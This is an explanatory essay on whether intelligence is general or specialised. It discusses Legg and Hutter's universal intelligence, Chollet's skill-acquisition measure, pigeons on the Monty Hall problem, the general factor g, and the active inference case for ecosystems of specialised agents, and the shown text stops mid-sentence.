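# Is intelligence specialised or general? Arguments from active inference and multi-agent research

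## What it means to call intelligence general or specialised

The debate over general and specialised intelligence is about whether intelligence is a single capacity that applies everywhere or a fit between an agent and its niche, meaning the range of situations and problems the agent meets. Psychologists took up versions of this question long before AI existed. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others that looked unrelated, and he proposed a single factor of general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. Evolutionary psychologists later described the mind as largely a collection of special-purpose mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced. AI researchers inherited both views. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the special-purpose view in Marvin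 Minsky's 1968 definition of AI, which refers to tasks that require intelligence when people do them, and contrasts it with John McCarthy's interest in machines that handle tasks nobody prepared them for.

In AI, the argument now centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Critics of AGI hold that people are specialists, so a machine good at everything is the wrong goal. Defenders can cite humans as an example of general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats human intelligence, in individuals and in civilisations, as the only example available for study.

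### Skill, learning and roles

A good deal of the disagreement comes from running together three properties.

Breadth of skill is the number of different tasks a system can do well without further learning. A handyman who can mend a tap, hang a door and rewire a lamp has more of it than a piano tuner. Breadth of learning is the number of different tasks a system can come to do well, given time and data. A newborn child can do almost nothing, but can grow up to speak any human language and tune pianos. Role specialisation is a division of labour within a group, in which agents do different parts of a task whether or not their abilities differ. In a restaurant kitchen, one cook may grill while another makes the sauces, even if they are equally good at both jobs.

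The newborn has few skills but can learn broadly, and the cooks have narrow roles but wide skills. Chess is a clearer example. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was at least his equal at chess. But Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

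A system can also have broad skills but learn nothing that lasts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests whether an AI has the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using test batteries like those psychologists use on people. One ability it tests is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI language models that can answer questions on a huge range of subjects, a score of zero on every part of this ability. That result covers only two models, the newer from 2025, and only learning after training, although training is itself learning on an enormous scale.

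Two researchers who define "general" differently can disagree about whether a system is general without disagreeing about any fact. *What General Intelligence Requires* defines general intelligence by breadth of learning, as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. *A Definition of AGI* relies much more on what the system can already do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises this confusion over definitions and denies that people are general in either sense.

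Roles and skills blur together too, even in work that puts a number on specialisation. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes each agent by a set of shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_R$ over $R$ environmental conditions, adding up to 1, and computes

$$SI(\alpha) = 1 - \frac{H(\alpha)}{\log R},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they spread. Four equal shares give an index of 0. Shares of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 give about 0.52. But the shares stand for an agent's "preference" or "expertise", and these are different things. A high index could mean that the agent can do only one job, or merely that it does only one.

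### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to define general intelligence for any system whatever comes from Legg and Hutter. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into an equation. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The universal intelligence of the agent is then

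$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of interaction.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
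- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, on some fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the weighted sum, the agent's score.

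Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already depend on it, they argue. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. (The unequal weights are also their reply to the No Free Lunch theorem, which concerns performance averaged evenly over all problems.)

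Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it excels only at chess, an environment with a long specification and therefore a tiny weight, and cannot exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. This learner repeats the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time, acts at random otherwise, and scores higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter also call the human brain "quite specialised", because much of it processes input from human senses, and they leave open whether people would outscore some learning algorithms by much, or at all.

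The score cannot be used as a practical test because no program can compute $K$. It also mixes skill with learning. A fast learner scores higher because it collects more reward, but an impossibly large look-up table with every answer worked out in advance would score just as well. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want machines that perform well, regardless of how the machines work.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

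For Chollet the look-up table is the whole problem. A developer can buy skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited training data, and neither purchase makes the system any better at the next task. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a chosen scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In slightly simplified notation,

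$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right].$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator assigns to solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. $GD$, generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution is still missing given the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training situations. "Priors" measures how much of the solution the system started with, and "experience" measures how much relevant new information it took in.

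Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.5, both with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second 0.9. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for the second. The first therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task, though a test of their final skill would show no difference.

The formula measures learning only within a chosen scope, and Chollet thinks no other kind of measure makes sense. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A battery of running, swimming and basketball tests would reveal a general factor, because fit people tend to do well at all of them, but the human body can survive almost nowhere in the universe. Human thought has similar limits. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do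 worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. Chollet calls human intelligence "highly specialized" but insists that it reaches far beyond the tasks that guided its evolution. Critics of AGI who use the first claim tend to leave out the second.

The usefulness of a definition tied to a scope of tasks depends on how well that scope is chosen. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, consists of abstract puzzles that require little prior knowledge beyond basic notions of objects, agents, number and geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts that efficient acquisition is one sign of intelligence.

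### Where the weights come from

Both definitions add up performance over many tasks, and the weights can decide which agent ranks higher. For example, with two environments, a specialist agent A might score 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B scores 0.6 in both. With equal weights, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.6. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and B still gets 0.6. A overtakes B when the first environment's weight passes 0.625, even though neither agent's abilities have changed.

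In Legg and Hutter's scheme, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have a ratio of four to one, so the first environment's program is two bits shorter than the second's. On a reference machine where the two programs have the same length, B scores higher.

The reference machine is in effect a programming language, and a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so changing machines changes $K$ by at most a constant. This constant hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long string. But when $K$ is in the exponent of a weight, a difference of ten bits can change the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter conceded that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents so long as the machines are simple.

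Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. The paper studies AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible $\Upsilon$. AIXI starts with the weights as its beliefs about which environment it is in, updates them as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, however poor, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a very large weight to an environment that looks ordinary while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy unless its expected future reward from doing so is already close to zero. Since it never departs, it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. If the policy guesses only one bit in three correctly, AIXI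 keeps guessing at that rate, which is worse than guessing at random.

An agent that acts helps to choose its own data, so a bad starting assumption can lead it to avoid the evidence that would correct that assumption. A system that only predicts does not get stuck like this, because the data keep coming whatever it guesses.

An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is based on another. Conversely, any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

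Two agents can be compared without weights if one does at least as well as the other in every environment. For example, an agent that scored 0.9 and 0.6 in the two environments above would beat both A and B on any positive weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this advantage over another across all computable environments, because wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. Comparison without weights becomes possible only after someone has narrowed the range of environments, and a narrowed range is close to what the specialist camp means by a niche.

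The machines in the proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but this offers a defender of general intelligence limited reassurance because nobody has said what a natural machine would be. Requiring that a machine be easy to translate into some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes a symmetry condition as one desirable property, while granting that such properties are elusive. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that dependence on the machine may be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. If chess-like environments have the shortest programs on the chosen machine, $\Upsilon$ measures chess intelligence.

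That answer seems right, but it means the universal measure doesn't give a single scale, because its weights could come from an agreed machine, from what people value, or from how often an agent meets each environment (its niche). *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better on Earth. None of this counts against a broad system once the range of tasks is chosen. If the range is the tasks that people care about, a single general learner, meaning one system trained to handle or learn tasks of every kind, might do best on all of them or on none, and we can only find out by experiment.

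### Two research traditions, and one system or many

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience. It holds that perception, learning and action all serve to raise the evidence for an agent's generative model, which is its probability model of how hidden causes in the world produce what it observes. This evidence depends on the observations the agent actually makes, so the theory ties an agent's success to its niche. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to AI design.

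Multi-agent research studies agents that share an environment and affect one another. The group can cause its members to specialise. In the simulated market of *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents with narrow roles improve because feedback keeps correcting the same kind of mistake, while a generalist's instructions only grow longer and more cautious. Narrow roles thus lead to narrow skills, which is one reason people confuse the two.

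The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because it affects whether researchers must make one system safe or many. With a single general learner, they can concentrate on its training, goals and behaviour under test. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may instead appear first as a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them general, whose general ability arises from how they work together. Firms and financial markets already do things that no single member could do. If AGI appears this way, testing each agent alone could miss the abilities that matter most, and researchers would need to examine the rules by which agents trade and communicate as closely as the agents themselves. The difference between skill and learning matters even for a single system, because a test of what it can do today may be a poor predictor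 of what it could learn to do next month.

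## Evidence from animals and human experts

### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show, a player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two and offers the player the chance to switch to the remaining closed one. Most people stay, although switching doubles the chance of winning. The first pick is right one time in three, and in those cases switching loses. In the other two-thirds of cases, the prize is behind one of the other two doors and the host has to open the empty one, so switching wins. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published this solution in 1990, she received 10,000 letters, 92 per cent of which disagreed with her.

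Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, tested pigeons on the Monty Hall problem. Six hungry birds each pecked one of three white-lit keys. All three keys then went dark for a second while a computer disabled one that was neither the bird's choice nor the prize. The other two turned green, and pecking the right one gave the bird about three seconds at a grain feeder. The birds did up to 100 trials a day for 30 days. Six students did the same task for points on a touch screen, with 200 trials each and no mention of doors or game shows. Another six pigeons and six students did a reversed version, in which the computer placed the prize after the first choice so that staying won two times in three.

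| | Better choice | Switching at the start | Switching at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | switch | 36.3% | 96.3% |
| Students | switch | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| Pigeons | stay | 30.2% | 4.3% |
| Students | stay | 30.0% | 27.7% |

The students came close to probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it wins. Someone who switches on two-thirds of trials wins 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of the time, or 56 per cent, while someone who always switches wins 67 per cent. Herbranson and Schroeder suggest that people try to work out the odds from the structure of the problem and get them wrong, while pigeons go by how often each choice has won. The mathematician Paul Erdős rejected every argument for switching until he saw a computer simulation of it.

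A different learning rule is enough to explain this, without assuming a different kind of intelligence. The birds learned to stay when staying was rewarded. In another version, where staying and switching were each rewarded one time in three, the birds came to behave differently from one another: one ended up switching on every trial, another on 2 per cent of trials, and a third on 40 per cent. An animal that repeats whatever happened to be rewarded early on would behave like this without any idea of where the grain was.

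It is also doubtful that pigeons are better at the task. They had more than ten times as many trials as the students, and food is a stronger incentive for a hungry pigeon than points are for a student. Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, found that students began switching on most trials much sooner than pigeons, and that most individuals in all three groups fell short of the best strategy. When the researchers raised the chance of winning after a switch to 90 per cent, every student and all but one pigeon learned to switch nearly every time, so part of the difficulty is telling a two-thirds chance of winning from a one-third chance by experience. Stagner (2013), in *Investigation of the Monty Hall Dilemma in Pigeons and Rats*, reports that pigeons switched only slightly more than people.

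Herbranson and Schroeder also had to drop a thirteenth student because the student already knew the problem, a reason that could not have applied to any pigeon. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015) report in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* that repeated trials make people more sensitive to the odds without leading them to the right reasoning. But a person can learn the answer from a magazine column without playing a single trial, and that way of acquiring a skill matters a good deal when judging breadth of learning.

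### Intelligence and its niche

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who builds robots that learn as infants do, rejects any single scale of intelligence because of differences like these. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he argues that evolution shapes each species to solve the family of problems in its niche. Ants cope with extreme climates and chemical environments that people could not. Animals that live where vision is useless can work out far more from smells than people can. By the ants' standards, human intelligence would not rank highly. Oudeyer concludes that human intelligence "is not general at all". The AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues make a related argument from chess.

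The human niche that Oudeyer describes, however, requires people to learn a very wide range of things, because its distinguishing feature is fast cultural change. He says people invent words, social rules and tools, including tools for thinking such as mathematics, and pass them on. Each generation of children therefore meets new ones, and human intelligence is adapted to learning them continually. His evidence that people are not general ("there are many, many problems at which we are very bad") is about breadth of skill, so it is compatible with people being able to learn broadly.

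Economists and psychologists use the term ecological rationality for the view that a decision rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. Probability matching, for example, loses points in a laboratory task with fixed odds, but it keeps a forager sampling the poorer patch, so the forager will notice sooner if that patch becomes the richer one. Herbert Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's capacities as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Mirta Galesic borrowed the image for the title of her talk at a Santa Fe Institute workshop, "Intelligence Needs (At Least) Two Blades", which is listed in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021).

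In one laboratory procedure, starlings make choices that look irrational. *Irrational choice and the value of information* attributes these choices to the procedure giving the birds information they cannot use. Their psychology is adapted to a world where an animal can use information to change what it does next. A clever biologist can invent an environment to explain nearly any mistake, so explanations of this kind are most useful when they predict which changes to the task will make the mistake go away.

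Sensitivity to context can also support the opposite conclusion. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, defends Macphail's hypothesis that all vertebrates probably have comparable intellectual abilities once experimenters correct for differences in senses, movement and incentives. In his tests, pigeons either showed the ability being tested or had the same biases as people. If Macphail is right, these differences explain much of the apparent variation in animal intelligence. Tests on pigeons are limited evidence for a claim about all vertebrates, but a species that fails a test outside its niche may lack the ability or may only lack a way to show it.

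### Whether intelligence belongs to the agent

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further than Oudeyer. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, just as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. They argue that this disposition always belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, surroundings, other agents and culture.

Barack and Jaegle argue from three imaginary men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto has no aids, but he is in Manhattan, and the regular street grid eventually gets him to the museum. Notto has a notebook of directions and gets there quickly. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car. Because the men have the same illness but very different success, Barack and Jaegle attribute the disposition to navigate to the man plus the notebook plus the grid. Their general test is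 to give a candidate system the occasion to perform. If it fails because of its own nature and not outside interference, the disposition must belong to some larger system. An agent does not perform tasks without a suitable context, just as a battery does not light bulbs without a wire or socket.

One objection is that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, yet nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle respond by adding a condition that something in the context counts as part of the intelligent system only if it isn't also needed across other types of task. Otto's notebook meets this condition, but oxygen doesn't, because he would also need it for tennis and mathematics. The condition should also exclude the agent, which is present in every task, but Barack and Jaegle exempt it by assuming an agent from the start.

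That exemption is a large concession, because it leaves unexamined whatever a person carries from one task to the next, which is what defenders of general intelligence are talking about. Barack and Jaegle even remark that a man without Wotto's illness could learn to steer by bent twigs or the angle of the sun. The woods would be the same for both men, so the difference in what they can learn must come from the men themselves.

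Barack and Jaegle conclude from their thesis that intelligence is context-bound, task-particular and incommensurable. The evidence for context-boundness is good, but only for performance. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort, and each would fail an aptitude test written for the other's world. They then imagine raising both from infancy in George's world, and argue that Fred might not excel there because his success depended on traits such as a tolerance for long and submissive apprenticeship. This shows that Fred's rank could change, but not how broadly he could learn, meaning how many different worlds he could have grown up to manage.

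The claim that intelligence is task-particular depends partly on how people count tasks. A mathematics exam with a calculator involves different mental operations from the same exam without one, so Barack and Jaegle treat them as different tasks. But different tasks can draw on a shared ability, and a student who understands algebra has an advantage in both exams. Barack and Jaegle accept that observation may show a connection between a test result and performance elsewhere, but they hold that the connection is never necessary. Defenders of general intelligence need only show that such connections are in fact observed.

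Incommensurability is the best supported of the three, in a limited form. It runs into the same problem of weights as universal intelligence, and that problem rules out a single ranking of all agents over all contexts. Barack and Jaegle infer that AGI "in the strict sense is impossible". Yet they accept comparisons once the tasks and context are fixed, and the usual definition of AGI, "matches people at the tasks people do", fixes the tasks. They reply that by the time such a machine existed, its technology would have changed the context of human intelligence too. That may well be true, but one could then compare the machine with people living in the new context. The argument therefore works against a system that excels in every possible context, but not against AGI as usually defined.

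### Human experts

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that individual human minds are specialised too. He is responding to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence does "more with less" by reusing a few compact ideas through analogy, as physicists use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. Kilov replies that human experts mostly rely on a very large stock of patterns specific to one domain, and that their apparent flexibility comes from the size of this stock. He proposes that AGI could likewise be an archipelago of experts, meaning a huge collection of specialised modules with no unifying principle. He argues that if people count as intelligent when they rely on specialised knowledge in this way, such a machine should too.

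His best-known evidence from chess is Chase and Simon's 1973 finding that experts remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. This shows that chess memory relies on familiar patterns, but not that chess players are narrow learners. A random board has no regularities, so knowledge of them would not help even a perfectly general learner. Studies of habit are stronger evidence of narrowness. After four puzzles with the same solution pattern, strong players applied it to a fifth and missed a better answer that weaker players found. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when experimenters changed the rules, as did expert accountants when a new tax law replaced an old one. These results cast some doubt on Legg and Hutter's confidence that Kasparov would remain formidable under new rules of chess,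 though the player who finds a change hardest may still be the strongest player.

Kilov also points out that Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0 but only drew their rematch 3–3 a month later, when both had computers to calculate tactics. This suggests that much of Kasparov's advantage came from calculation, though it is only one pair of matches and provides little evidence about his other mental abilities.

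The surgical evidence is more ambiguous than Kilov suggests. One study found no correlation between surgeons' scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery and either their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had done. Only earlier practice on that simulator predicted the scores. Kilov takes this as proof that surgical skill is narrow. But he also cites a study in which simulator scores were a poor guide to performance on patients, so the simulators may not have been much like surgery. He cites a third study for the claim that skill at one procedure fails to carry over to similar ones. Its title, "Effect of visual-spatial ability on learning of spatially-complex surgical skills", suggests that a single ability affects how people learn a range of surgical skills, which counts against such narrow specialisation.

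Research on transfer, the use in one domain of something learned in another, supports one of Kilov's points and qualifies another. Gick and Holyoak had people read about a general who split his army into small groups and sent them along separate roads to attack a fortress at the same moment. They then asked how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found this solution unprompted. When told to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent reached a full or partial solution in another. So people rarely notice a distant analogy, but most can use it when somebody points it out. Mathematical analogies are harder to use. In a study by Novick and Holyoak, only 50 to 68 per cent of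 people succeeded even when told which numbers corresponded.

Almost all of this evidence measures how experts perform on unfamiliar tasks before they have had time to learn them. Radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and neurologists do poorly on heart cases. Kilov is right that experts have only a modest breadth of skill and that training in one field rarely improves performance in another. But a neurologist could have trained as a cardiologist. Kilov also says that people learn to apply abstract ideas in new fields by accumulating knowledge of those fields, which is a form of learning. A system of fixed modules could match human experts in every skill they have now and still be unable to learn a new one. Kilov's conclusion about AGI follows if intelligence is skill, but the evidence has little bearing on intelligence defined as the capacity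 to acquire skill.

### The general factor

People's scores on different tests correlate positively, which is the pattern behind Spearman's *g*. We would expect little correlation if minds were nothing but separate skills. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, puts the share of human variation explained by one general factor at about 40 per cent.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence from other animals and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. Mice are the most thoroughly studied. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which mice took five learning tasks that made different demands on them. Performance on all five correlated positively, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variation. Most bird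 species tested so far give comparable results. Song sparrows are an exception, with two factors instead of one, perhaps because individual birds' scores were unreliable from year to year.

Psychologists and biologists published 28 commentaries alongside the review by Burkart and colleagues, and several dispute its inference from correlations to a mechanism. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the same objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina object that the review uses "general intelligence" in several different senses.

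The objection from statistics is correct, and Godfrey Thomson first raised it against Spearman in 1916. Suppose a mind consists of 100 unrelated processes, each of which works better in some people than in others. Each test draws on 25 of them, picked at random, and the score is their sum. Two tests will on average share 25 × 25/100 = 6.25 processes, a quarter of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.25. Now take a battery of $n$ tests that all correlate at $r$ and extract the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. Its share of the total variation is

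$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}.$$

With five tests and $r = 0.25$, the formula gives 2/5, or 40 per cent. A mind with no general process has therefore produced a general factor of the size reported in people and mice, even though it is very unlikely that any of its 100 processes takes part in all five tests. If the five tests had nothing in common, the formula would still give 20 per cent.

A shared cause may also not be intellectual, since a sick or frightened mouse will do badly at everything. The factor describes differences within a population, so it does not measure how general any one agent is, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out. If every member of a species had an equally good all-purpose learning mechanism, that mechanism would contribute nothing to *g* because it would cause no differences between individuals.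 The mechanisms behind the factor may also vary between species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals' scores depend more on associative learning, and people's on working out rules. The same caution applies to a common factor in the benchmark scores of AI systems.

Positive correlations are still evidence against the idea that each skill grows at the expense of the rest, because scores would then tend to correlate negatively. Barack and Jaegle say that *g* measures only performance on tests in classroom-like settings, and they cite research in which it predicts little else. But *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes general intelligence in people as a predictor of health and survival. Kilov's islands can also coexist with a general factor, since someone who learns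 quickly may learn chess, surgery and accountancy faster than other people but still have to learn each one separately.

### Habitats and senses

The range of places where people live is the clearest evidence for general learning. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, describes how humans evolved on the African savannah and then settled deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands by adapting their clothing, shelter, agriculture and navigation. He calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", an ability that helps in acquiring other abilities. Klotz doubts that it is worth much in the long run, since horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* without it. But how long a lineage survives does not show how generally its members can learn.

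It is less clear how much of this range belongs to individuals. A city dweller left alone on the tundra would probably die. People live in such places because earlier generations worked out how and taught their children, which is what Oudeyer means by the human niche and Barack and Jaegle by context. But a newborn from any human population can grow up in any of these cultures, while an ant given the same upbringing could not learn them. Humans therefore seem to share a general capacity to absorb the cultural knowledge specific to each place.

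The narrow range of human senses limits what reaches the brain directly. People cannot see radio waves or hear the calls bats use to navigate, but a radio telescope or a microphone can convert these signals into something people can see or hear, and then study like anything else. Specialised machinery in one part of a mind also does not rule out general learning in another. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017), another reply to Burkart and colleagues, agrees with them that animals can have both. Hauser (2017), in *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, objects to the assumption that a theory of the mind must choose between the two.

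*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to sort images of tissue into benign and malignant. They then classified new images as well as experienced pathologists. The review treats this as ordinary pattern recognition and a rather specific adaptation of pigeons. Their eyesight is no doubt a specific adaptation, but the birds used the eyes and brains they already had to learn a task that no wild pigeon ever needed to do.

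## The active inference argument for an ecosystem of specialised agents

Specialised parts and general learning coexist in biology, but AI developers still have to choose what to build. Friston and colleagues try to settle that choice from theory. Their white paper, published at the end of 2022 and revised in January 2024, starts from the physics of things that persist. It recommends that developers connect many agents, human and artificial, that each know their own surroundings, instead of "merely adding more data, parameters, or layers" to a single model.

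All 20 authors list the research lab of VERSES, an AI company, among their affiliations, and two of them, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, founded the company. VERSES planned to sell software based on active inference, so the authors had a commercial stake in the conclusion.

### Intelligence as self-evidencing

Friston and colleagues define intelligence as "the capacity to accumulate evidence for a generative model of one's sensed world", and call this self-evidencing. The model covers the agent's preferred way of living as well as its surroundings. A fish's model, for example, gives a high probability to being in water. A fish on a river bank therefore gets observations that are very improbable under its model, and it can raise the evidence for the model by flopping back into the water. On this view, an agent that maximises reward is a special case, with vague expectations about everything except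 one outcome, which it expects very strongly.

To calculate the evidence exactly, an agent would have to add up the probability of its observation $o$ over every hidden cause $s$ that might have produced it. For a large model, that takes far too long. The usual way round this is to choose a belief $q(s)$, which gives a probability to each cause, and work out its variational free energy:

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\log_2 \frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}.$$

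Here $p(o,s)$ is the probability that the model gives to the cause and the observation together. Splitting it into $p(s|o)\,p(o)$ gives

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\log_2 \frac{q(s)}{p(s|o)} \;-\; \log_2 p(o).$$

The sum measures how far $q$ is from the correct belief $p(s|o)$, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore never lower than $-\log_2 p(o)$, the "surprise" of the observation, and equals it only when the belief is correct. Splitting $p(o,s)$ into $p(o|s)\,p(s)$ instead gives

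$$F = \underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\,\log_2 \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\,\log_2 p(o|s)}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

Complexity measures how much the agent's belief has changed, and accuracy measures how well the new belief explains the observation.

Friston and colleagues imagine someone locked in a large dark room who gradually works out by touch that there is an elephant in it. Suppose she starts out thinking an elephant is as likely as not. She then touches something that feels like a trunk, which has a probability of 0.8 if there is an elephant and 0.2 if there isn't. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, a surprise of one bit. Three possible beliefs give these results:

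| Belief that there is an elephant | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the touch) | 0 | −1.32 | 1.32 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.28 | −0.72 | 1.00 |
| 100% (jumps to certainty) | 1.00 | −0.32 | 1.32 |

Ignoring the evidence carries the same penalty as overreacting to it. The table also shows that "complexity" here means how much an agent changes its beliefs. It does not directly measure how many subjects the agent knows about or how many parameters its model has, so an argument from low complexity to small, specialised agents needs further steps.

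When an agent chooses an action, it must use the free energy it expects afterwards. Friston and colleagues split this into the information the agent expects to gain and the value of the outcomes it expects. Because of the first part, the woman in the dark room should look for a light switch even if she has no other use for light. Friston and colleagues conclude that an intelligent agent must be curious. Curiosity leads an agent to extend its model, so self-evidencing alone does not keep the agent narrow.

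### From one agent to many

The argument for an ecosystem begins with examples from nature. Colonies of slime mould navigate surfaces, schools of fish detect light gradients that no single fish can sense, and the cells of an embryo together form a workable body. Friston and colleagues say that systems "competent in their domain of specialization" exist at every scale, and that more complex intelligences consist of simpler ones. They describe human intelligence as the collective intelligence of neurons.

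That last example could equally support a single general learner. A neuron can do very little, but a brain can learn chess, surgery and accountancy, so an engineer could take the brain as a model for one large system with many components.

The argument also uses the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a system that controls its surroundings needs at least as many degrees of freedom as the things it controls. For example, if eight kinds of disturbance each need a different response and a regulator has only four responses, it will fail against at least four of them. Friston and colleagues add a maximum to this minimum, using the complexity term, because an agent that minimises free energy carries no more complexity than it needs to predict its observations. A good model should therefore match the richness of its niche, so the broader the niche, the broader the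 model it favours.

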